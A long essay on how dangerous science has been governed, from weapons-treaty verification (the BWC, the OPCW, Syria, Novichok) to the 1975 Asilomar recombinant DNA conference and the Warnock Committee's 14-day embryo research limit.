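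False accusations were just as hard to settle. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Many of the yellow spots turned out to be bee droppings, and nobody has substantiated the charge. In 2022 Russia made allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and, according to CBW Events, called a formal consultative meeting under the convention. The participants did not agree on a finding. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it.

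Early discovery might not have stopped the Soviet programme either. The United States had judged germ weapons useless and did not want to respond to a breach by making them, so exposure would have embarrassed Moscow and perhaps lost it other agreements, but would not have taken away any military advantage.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the verification system it lacked. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. The parties then began negotiating a binding protocol. Under the draft, they would declare relevant laboratories and plants and accept visits, as well as investigations when a party suspected a breach.

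By early 2001 the text still contained more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise. In July the United States rejected it and said it could not support further talks on that basis.

Venkatesh Varma, who took part for India, gives several motives for the American refusal in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. The United States had large biodefence programmes and a large biotechnology industry, and feared for the secrets of both. It also had its own ways of watching rivals, so it expected to gain less from the protocol than others would. But the United States was far from the only obstacle. Russia wanted agreed threshold quantities, which the Americans saw as a loophole, and opposed investigations of unusual outbreaks of disease. China, India, Pakistan and Iran wanted common rules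 on exports of biological materials, because Western states ran their own export controls and could refuse to sell. Some of the requested changes were incompatible with one another. The text needed consensus, so any of these disputes could have blocked it. Because the United States refused it, the other governments did not have to show whether they would have accepted it.

### Can inspectors check a biology laboratory?

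Inspectors of nuclear plants measure the material and draw up a balance, but this does not work for bacteria because they grow. With enough nutrients, bacteria that divide every half hour double twenty times in ten hours, so one milligram becomes about a kilogram. A state could therefore keep a lawful seed stock, destroy everything else before an inspection and regrow it afterwards.

The equipment doesn't reveal a weapons program either, since a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon. Inspectors would have to visit so many innocent sites that most of their suspicions would be wrong. Suppose they visit 5,000 sites, one of which makes weapons, and wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent ones. They would suspect about fifty innocent sites and at most one guilty one. Inspectors could also leave with a company's most valuable property in a swab sample.

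Science has since made the task harder. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, describes benchtop machines that let users make pieces of DNA in-house, so no supplier sees the order.

Supporters of inspection reply that a small laboratory is the wrong test. An army that wants to fight with germs needs to produce them in bulk, fill munitions, test them and train troops, and each step leaves traces. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each and bunkers for filling and storing bombs. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, they saw chambers for testing explosively released aerosols, which a vaccine maker does not need. Combining different signs also reduces false alarms. In the example above, a second, independent check with the same 1% error rate would cut the average number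 of innocent sites under suspicion from fifty to 0.5. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a large vaccine plant could fail both checks for the same innocent reason.

Iraq offers the best evidence on both sides. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, after the inspectors pressed it, Iraq admitted producing germ agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted that too in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. Getting these admissions took four years and a defection, even though the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

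As critics say, no inspectorate could guarantee finding a few scientists working in one room, but the Soviet programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention was thousands of times larger. Routine inspections would probably have made it much harder to run, if the Soviet government had allowed them to be carried out honestly.

### Where the biological talks stand

For two decades after 2001 the parties kept verification off the formal agenda. In 2022 they set up a working group to examine it again, along with six other subjects, before the next review conference in 2027. Revill recounts that because the group works by consensus, one delegation was able to block a plan in December 2024 to call a special conference. The conference would have created two bodies, one to advise on science and the other to help members use biology for peaceful purposes.

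By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because everything is provisional until they agree on the whole report, and they left the hardest subjects until last, including trade sanctions and whether the new bodies should themselves decide by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and also records American questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Governments had already split in February over whether every verification measure must be binding or whether voluntary ones could help, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and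 some reflections* (2026).

The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the group agreed to the whole draft, it would only set up another group to continue discussing verification, not create inspectors. The convention has a permanent staff of four and a budget of about $2.1 million a year.

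### How chemical inspections work

Negotiators in Geneva spent more than a decade on the chemical treaty. Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 made the work more urgent, and the end of the Cold War removed Soviet objections to inspectors. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, came into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Like the biological convention, it defines the weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner holds it for a permitted use in a suitable quantity. But it also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that inspectors use to decide where to concentrate.

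| | Typical chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, VX, mustard gas: few uses except as weapons | A state may hold at most one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection |
| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Plants declare output above low thresholds and admit inspectors above higher ones |
| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Plants declare output above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200 |

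The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system, which works in four steps:

1. Within 30 days of joining, a state declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and its plans for destroying both. Each year it also declares its relevant chemical industry.
2. Inspectors check the declared weapons, seal or tag them, and watch their destruction.
3. Other inspectors make routine visits to industrial plants to compare records, equipment and sometimes samples with the declarations. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice.
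4. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, though it can cover secret equipment and negotiate over which rooms the team enters.

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state therefore needs 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas a single veto in the Security Council can block an investigation under the biological convention.

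Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and it may expose how it gathered any secret intelligence it relied on. Up to five days can also pass between the first notice and inspectors entering the buildings. That is long enough to clear out a small laboratory, though hardly a factory, and inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. Routine inspections are also infrequent. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial plants a year out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection, or about one visit per plant every twenty years, although it visits riskier plants more often.

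Chemical companies helped design this system. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and firms hosted trial inspections in the late 1980s to find out what a visit would disrupt. The companies pressed for workable thresholds and protection of trade secrets. They wanted to shed their association with poison gas and to protect their sales, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states outside it. During the US Senate's ratification debate in 1997, the American industry association warned that staying out could cost its members $600 million a year in sales. By contrast, American drug companies later opposed routine visits under the biological protocol.

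In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. With that, all 72,304 tonnes declared by the treaty's parties had been destroyed. Russia had finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, and the other parties let them continue under closer reporting. Some of the American delay arose because people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado feared the smoke from incinerators and persuaded Congress to make the army look for other methods.

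### Syria and the nerve-agent poisonings

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people and the United States threatened to bomb government forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams had removed them all by June 2014. This took a large stock out of a civil war, but the attacks continued. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts that UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, which Syria and Russia denied. Any list of controlled chemicals has limits, and the treaty's schedules omit chlorine because so much of it is used to treat water, though using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty.

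In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint team that had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members then assigned that job to their own staff, by 82 votes to 24. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, the first such penalty in the treaty's history. A consensus rule would have prevented both decisions. But the penalty was mild and came four years after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that killed about 90 people.

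The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not resolve those doubts while President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled access. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to inspectors. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports more than 100 other suspected sites. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), and in July the OPCW restored Syria's vote. In August its teams confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction there since 2014, according to a November 2026 report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

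The nerve-agent poisonings exposed a different gap. In March 2018, five months after the OPCW had confirmed the end of Russia's declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

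In both cases the OPCW took samples and confirmed the type of poison, but it did not say who was responsible. In 2019 its members added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. They did this without a formal amendment, using the treaty's faster procedure for revising technical lists. The poison in Navalny's blood was a variant that the new entries did not cover, although the general ban did. Inspectors who check quantities measured in tonnes have little chance of finding the few grams needed for an assassination.

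### How much the inspectors explain

States destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the treaty that had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the biological treaty, which had none, and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. This contrast is not strong evidence for verification, because the treaties came two decades apart and the Cold War was over by the time the chemical treaty was signed in 1993. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of America's chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making them, so much of the tonnage might have been destroyed anyway.

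The weapons' military value also makes the two treaties harder to compare. Governments insisted on inspectors for chemical weapons partly because they thought those weapons useful enough to tempt countries to cheat. If that temptation was still stronger for chemical than for biological weapons in the 1990s, the chemical treaty's better record is even more impressive. But the major powers had largely lost interest in gas by then, and it is hard to say which ban they were more tempted to break.

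Russia after the Cold War offers a closer comparison, because the same state faced both kinds of control. In 1992 it agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits to biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. It joined the chemical treaty in 1997, and OPCW inspectors watched it destroy its declared stocks from 2002 to 2017. The binding treaty with a permanent inspectorate outlasted the informal arrangement. The comparison is still imperfect, because most of the chemical inspections came a decade after the biological visits. Russia had also already admitted to its chemical stocks, whereas in its biological laboratories it had a breach of an existing treaty to hide.

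The firmest evidence about inspections comes from the chemical treaty itself. Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, and their presence makes large-scale production risky. But they have a poor record of finding what a determined government hides, as with Syria's chemical weapons and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

Neither treaty is evidence of what inspectors would have achieved in 1972. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused to admit them, so the realistic alternative to a biological ban without inspections was no ban. The weak treaty did eventually have some use. When Yeltsin outlawed the Soviet programme in April 1992, the decree's stated purpose was to meet Russia's international obligations on biological weapons.

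## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

The bans on biological and chemical weapons came from governments and dealt with deliberate harm. In the early 1970s a small group of biologists began to worry that their own experiments might cause a disease by accident. They paused some of the work, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on safety rules.

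### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. They cut the DNA from each source with restriction enzymes, which cut only at particular sequences. In 1972 researchers at Stanford found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. A scientist can attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy, or clone, the gene.

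The first alarm came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to grow the virus's genes in *E. coli*. When she described this on a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in human intestines and can pass plasmids to other bacteria, so a cancer gene inside it might spread. Several million people had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine, and the limited evidence showed no rise in cancer, but Berg could not rule out the danger and postponed the experiment.

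Laboratory habits added to the worry. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes researchers who handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged tubes. Many had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs.

By mid-1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference that June. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

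### The pause

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any harm and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had assessed the hazards, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

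Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. One supplier of restriction enzymes encouraged this by enclosing a notice that told buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments, according to Peterson (2010) in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same work. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

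### Four days in February

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Most were molecular biologists who did recombinant DNA research or planned to. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, and four were lawyers. Berg settled the final list of participants.

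The organisers invited one prominent critic, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the radical scientists' group Science for the People. Beckwith couldn't come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead. The group sent an open letter, which the conference never formally discussed, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say.

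The scientists nearly failed to agree among themselves. A working group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes and wanted to forbid the most dangerous. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that such recommendations would become law. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions. Most of the group on animal viruses thought that existing rules for tumour viruses would usually be enough, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted to wait for safer organisms. Specialists in each field suspected that the others would restrict work they didn't understand.

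Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones. People who disagreed about the worst experiments could still agree about the rest. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed a second idea, which was to breed bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory.

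On the third evening, the lawyers told the scientists that they might have to pay for any injuries they caused, and that the Department of Labor might end up regulating their laboratories. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. The next morning, Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one by asking who agreed that work should proceed with safeguards. Just before lunch, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people opposed it, though any one of them could have blocked it if the conference had required consensus. They included Lederberg, Watson and Cohen, who objected to approving something without seeing the final wording.

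### Matching precautions to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out four levels of containment. The higher levels combine physical barriers with biological ones, meaning host bacteria and gene carriers that cannot thrive outside the laboratory.

| Estimated risk | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|
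| **Minimal** | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| **Low** | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Safer organisms once they become available |
| **Moderate** | Also gloves, and lower air pressure inside so that air flows in | Organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| **High** | Also airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of air and waste | Organisms that have passed rigorous tests |

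Suppose a scientist wants to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and clone the fragments to find a particular gene. Nobody yet knows what each fragment does, and one might contain a hidden virus. A monkey virus is more likely than a frog virus to infect people, because monkeys are closer relatives. The experiment therefore needs a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. The scientist could do the same experiment with frog DNA in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest available host. Once the scientist has purified the monkey gene, knows its function and can judge it harmless, work on it can also move to a low-risk laboratory.

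The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. US rules later required weakened strains, and in one of these only about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. If only one cell in a million escapes the laboratory, and the two barriers fail independently, the chance that a given cell both escapes and survives is about one in 100 trillion.

Large volumes weaken this protection. Ten litres of dense culture hold about ten trillion bacteria, so some 100,000 might survive if someone poured it all down the drain. The conference asked scientists to put off experiments with more than ten litres if the product could be harmful, and to put off cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

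Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk levels were largely guesses. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. That is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's problem of acting too early or too late, because relaxing a strict rule is easier than tightening a lax one after an industry has developed under it.

### From a show of hands to federal guidelines

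The statement had no legal force. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most American research of this kind, and an NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules.

Writing detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. A draft in the summer of 1975 looked weaker than the Asilomar text, so Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the draft. Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that July, then held a public meeting with advisers who included ethicists, students and a judge. The guidelines that NIH (1976) announced on 23 June were stricter than the scientists' recommendations.

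The NIH guidelines initially bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though other federal agencies agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded. Companies that used their own money were largely outside this system. The government later pressured them by announcing that the Food and Drug Administration would approve products of recombinant DNA only if the developers had followed the guidelines.

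Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations partly because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH published proposed changes, invited comments and replied to them. No scientist or university could veto a change, whereas any nuclear-weapon state can veto an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978, experts reviewed the evidence and concluded that the worst fears were unfounded and, in particular, that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. From January 1979 NIH relaxed the rules for most work with that strain.

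In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked for a lay chairman and more members from outside science on the advisory committee. Fredrickson feared that these members would not understand the technology but later decided that they had eased the political tension. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials and gave it a broader mandate. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes the Asilomar protocols as still in force in the United States and influential around the world.

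### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge held a hearing on whether to allow the research at Harvard and MIT. The city appointed a review board of mostly ordinary residents and threatened a complete ban if the board could not propose acceptable rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976 while scientists explained their experiments and argued over safety.

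In February 1977 the city council allowed the work to go ahead, but added regular laboratory inspections and a local biohazards committee to the federal requirements. The city ordinance applied to everyone doing the research in the city, regardless of funding, so it also covered private companies, which the NIH rules did not.

These residents spent months learning about the research and then permitted it, although scientists had feared that lay people would ban what they did not understand. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and Issues in Science and Technology gives public participation much of the credit. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case, but local rules clearly did not drive those companies away.

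### Why most scientists complied

Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. Academic scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it and explaining how they made it, so anyone who broke the rules to be first would have had to reveal the experiment to get credit. NIH strengthened this check by asking journals to have authors describe their safety precautions.

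NIH could also withdraw its money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and NIH took away some of his grants. Without the guidelines, researchers would probably have faced stricter rules. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. None passed, partly because scientists could point to the rules they were already following.

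The pause was easier to keep because it lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. A researcher who broke it had little to gain compared with what a government might gain from a secret weapon.

Compliance was worse when these conditions were weaker. Before Asilomar, Lewis would share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. In early 1977 a team at UCSF that was racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach became public only months later, through a journalist. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites the case as evidence that the rules did little to restrain commercially driven races. One breach does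 not show that violations were common, but with so little monitoring others could easily have gone unnoticed. The Asilomar organisers had drafted a section on checking compliance, but the participants never discussed it and the final statement left it out.

### Should scientists have decided alone?

Critics accept that the biologists were unusually cautious, but object that they also chose which dangers counted. In *Is self-regulation enough today?*, Weiner (1999) argues, as do other scholars, that the conference reduced a broad public question to a technical one about containment. It did not address whether people should alter human genes, who would own the results or who might turn them into weapons. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argues in a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually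 produced "reactive distrust".

The omission of commerce looks especially bad in hindsight. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that Cohen and Boyer had developed. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified. Cobb thinks that publicity at the time would have made self-regulation look like a way to get rich. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and licences for the patent eventually earned more than $250 million. None of this shows that the scientists were insincere about safety, and several of their rules slowed the work of people who stood to profit. But the public did not know about the conflict of interest, so they could not take it into account.

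The organisers left weapons out partly because the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with them. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret programme that was violating the treaty at the time. A debate might have alerted other biologists to the danger, but it probably would not have stopped a programme that Soviet officials were willing to lie about.

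Defenders reply that the agenda had to be narrow. The participants barely agreed on laboratory safety in four days, and would almost certainly have failed if they had also tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering. Berg has argued that early caution helped the technology succeed because it reassured the public and gave laboratories common rules. The meeting was also more open than most scientific conferences, since journalists attended throughout on condition that they published nothing until it ended.

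Some defenders add that no recombinant organism has caused an epidemic, but that would also be true without the rules if the experiments were harmless all along. Watson thought the precautions largely unnecessary, and the later evidence fits his view as well as it fits Berg's. Fredrickson would rule out such hindsight and judge the participants by what they could have known in 1975. By that standard, a short pause and some adjustable precautions were a sensible way to guard against a small chance of disaster.

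Asilomar's defenders have the better case on how to begin, because a few experts could see the danger before anyone else and act within months. The critics are more persuasive about what came next, since the rules gained much of their public acceptance after NIH and Cambridge let outsiders take part. When Britain took up the question of embryo research in 1982, it appointed a committee of both experts and lay people from the outset.

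### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar". Two of its organisers, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, wanted to include people the first conference had left out. According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), the participants included social scientists, policymakers, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". Researchers from China and the Global South also attended, as did Indigenous people who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources.

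Participants discussed five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology in society. One of the most urgent topics was "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Human immune systems might fail to recognise such microbes.

The meeting produced no joint statement. Cobb, who took part, explains that there was no single priority and that participants soon realised they could not agree on even one position paper per theme. Instead, they drafted nearly 30 "entreaties" (earnest requests for consideration), and the organisers published the 27 that met the threshold of about 30 endorsements. Some made fairly detailed proposals, such as a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biology, while two on genetic engineering in conservation only set out the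 arguments on both sides.

Requiring the support of only one participant in ten kept what Buchanan and Tullock call decision-making costs very low. The other nine could tolerate this because an entreaty binds nobody. The wider guest list also made agreement harder, but it was probably not the main obstacle. The participants in 1975 had one question to answer and wanted to get back to their experiments, whereas those in 2025 had dozens of questions and no pause to lift. Imperiale doubts that a meeting like the original could happen again, because the tools are now cheap and available to researchers almost everywhere.

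## The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit on embryo research

In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee to advise on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a human egg in the laboratory. Unlike the Asilomar meeting, where scientists wrote rules for their own work, the committee had only one embryologist among its sixteen members. The committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and it is still in force.

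The first child conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was four years old when the committee began work. IVF still usually failed. At Bourn Hall, the clinic run by the technique's two pioneers, doctors operated to collect eggs 967 times in 1983 and achieved 192 pregnancies, about one per five operations. To improve the odds, doctors gave women drugs that ripened several eggs at once, which often produced more embryos than they could safely transfer. This left living human embryos outside the body with no prospect of entering a womb, and no British statute governed what scientists could do with them.

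The chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher who headed a Cambridge college. The other members included six doctors, the embryologist Anne McLaren, several lawyers, two social workers and a professor of theology. The government asked them to recommend policies and safeguards for developments in human fertilisation and embryology, but not to reopen the law on abortion. They took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the members never published this evidence or showed how it had influenced them.

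They also chose not to seek international agreement. Countries had different laws and moral traditions, they reasoned, and should form their own views first.

### Why fourteen days

*Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Warnock, 1984) asks how people ought to treat an embryo. It leaves open when a person begins, because the committee thought that question mixed fact with moral judgement. The committee concluded that an embryo deserved some protection in law, though less than a child, and most members could accept research under strict control. They then had to decide when the research must stop.

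A fertilised egg divides into a ball of similar cells, which starts to attach to the womb on about day 6 and finishes between days 11 and 13. Many of these cells form the placenta and membranes, and the body develops from a small disc inside. On day 14 or 15, cells heap up at one end of the disc to form the primitive streak, the first recognisable feature of the future body. Sometimes two streaks form and the embryo becomes identical twins, but it cannot split into twins after this stage. The committee therefore treated the streak as the start of individual development. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* attributes much of this scientific argument to McLaren.

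Other markers were available, and witnesses proposed several.

| Who proposed it | Limit | Days after fertilisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Some groups** | Start of attachment to the womb | About 6 |
| **Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians** | End of attachment | 11 to 13 |
| **British Medical Association** | A fixed number of days | 14 |
| **Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists** | Start of early neural development | 17 |
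| **Those who thought only pain mattered** | Neural tube begins to close, less a few days for safety | Up to 22 or 23 |

Warnock's committee admitted that it could not choose among the possible limits on biological grounds. It wrote that development is continuous and that there is "no one single identifiable stage" after which an embryo should not be kept alive. But it also said that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

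*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* objects to calling the 14-day limit arbitrary, because the committee gave reasons for it. Those reasons narrow the range of possible limits but don't pick out one day. The twinning argument is also weaker than it first looks, because the fact that an embryo might become two people doesn't mean there is nothing to protect.

### What a clear line is worth

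The better argument for the 14-day limit is that people can check compliance by counting days. If the law had instead required scientists to stop before an embryo acquired serious moral importance, each researcher would have had to decide when that was, usually while hoping to continue, and an inspector who disagreed could not have proved the researcher wrong. With a limit in days, an inspector needs only two dates from the laboratory's records. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* compares the ban to a brick wall, because a lawyer whose client asks to go past day 14 can only answer no.

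Someone who thinks research should stop at day 10 and someone who would allow 20 days may both prefer an enforceable 14-day limit to a vague standard. Choosing between 13 days and 15 is then a little like choosing a format for distress signals, where it matters most that everyone uses the same one. A number also makes it harder for the limit to loosen gradually, since anyone who wants more time has to ask for it in public.

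The drawback is that the law forbids an experiment on day 15 that may be no worse than one it allowed on day 13, and might be more useful. The argument is also little help against proposals for a different number, because 28 days is just as easy to count. To defend 14, the limit's supporters have to return to the biology or to the promise made to the public.

### The members who disagreed

The committee decided by majority, and members who disagreed wrote dissents that appear at the end of the report. Two members dissented on surrogacy, three opposed all experiments on embryos, and four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. Judging by the signatures, members favored allowing research by thirteen to three, but favored allowing scientists to create embryos for it by only nine to seven.

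The three opponents of all embryo research argued that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They held that an embryo has that potential from fertilisation, so they could not accept any limit in days. They denied that a ban would end progress against infertility, and said that heart surgeons had improved transplants without ever operating on a patient they intended to die. They also predicted that the limits would be loosened, and noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days.

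The four dissenting members saw a moral difference between using an embryo that already existed and making one that would never have a chance to develop. The majority replied that the embryo's prospects were the same in both cases, because nobody would transfer it to a womb. A ban on creating embryos would also have stopped most research on fertilisation, since a successful experiment produces an embryo.

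Under a consensus rule, any one of these seven members could have blocked the recommendations on research. The committee instead printed their objections alongside its recommendations, which gave Parliament both a definite proposal and the strongest arguments against it.

### From the report to the 1990 Act

The committee said its most urgent recommendation by far was to create an independent licensing authority with a lay chair. Scientists would have to apply for a licence for each project, explain why they could not do the work without human embryos, and state how many they would use and for how many days. Inspectors would check the records, and keeping an embryo past the limit would be a crime.

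Parliament took six years to turn the committee's proposals into law. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which had both given evidence to the committee, then set up a voluntary licensing scheme that followed its rules. Scientists and patients campaigned for the research. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue.

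The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the licensing authority, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the HFEA, the Act limits research to 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The Act gave researchers legal security, and patients got better treatments. People who believe an embryo has a right to life lost the argument, but they got criminal penalties and a time limit, neither of which had existed before. This was better for them than no rules, but much worse than the ban MPs had supported in 1985.

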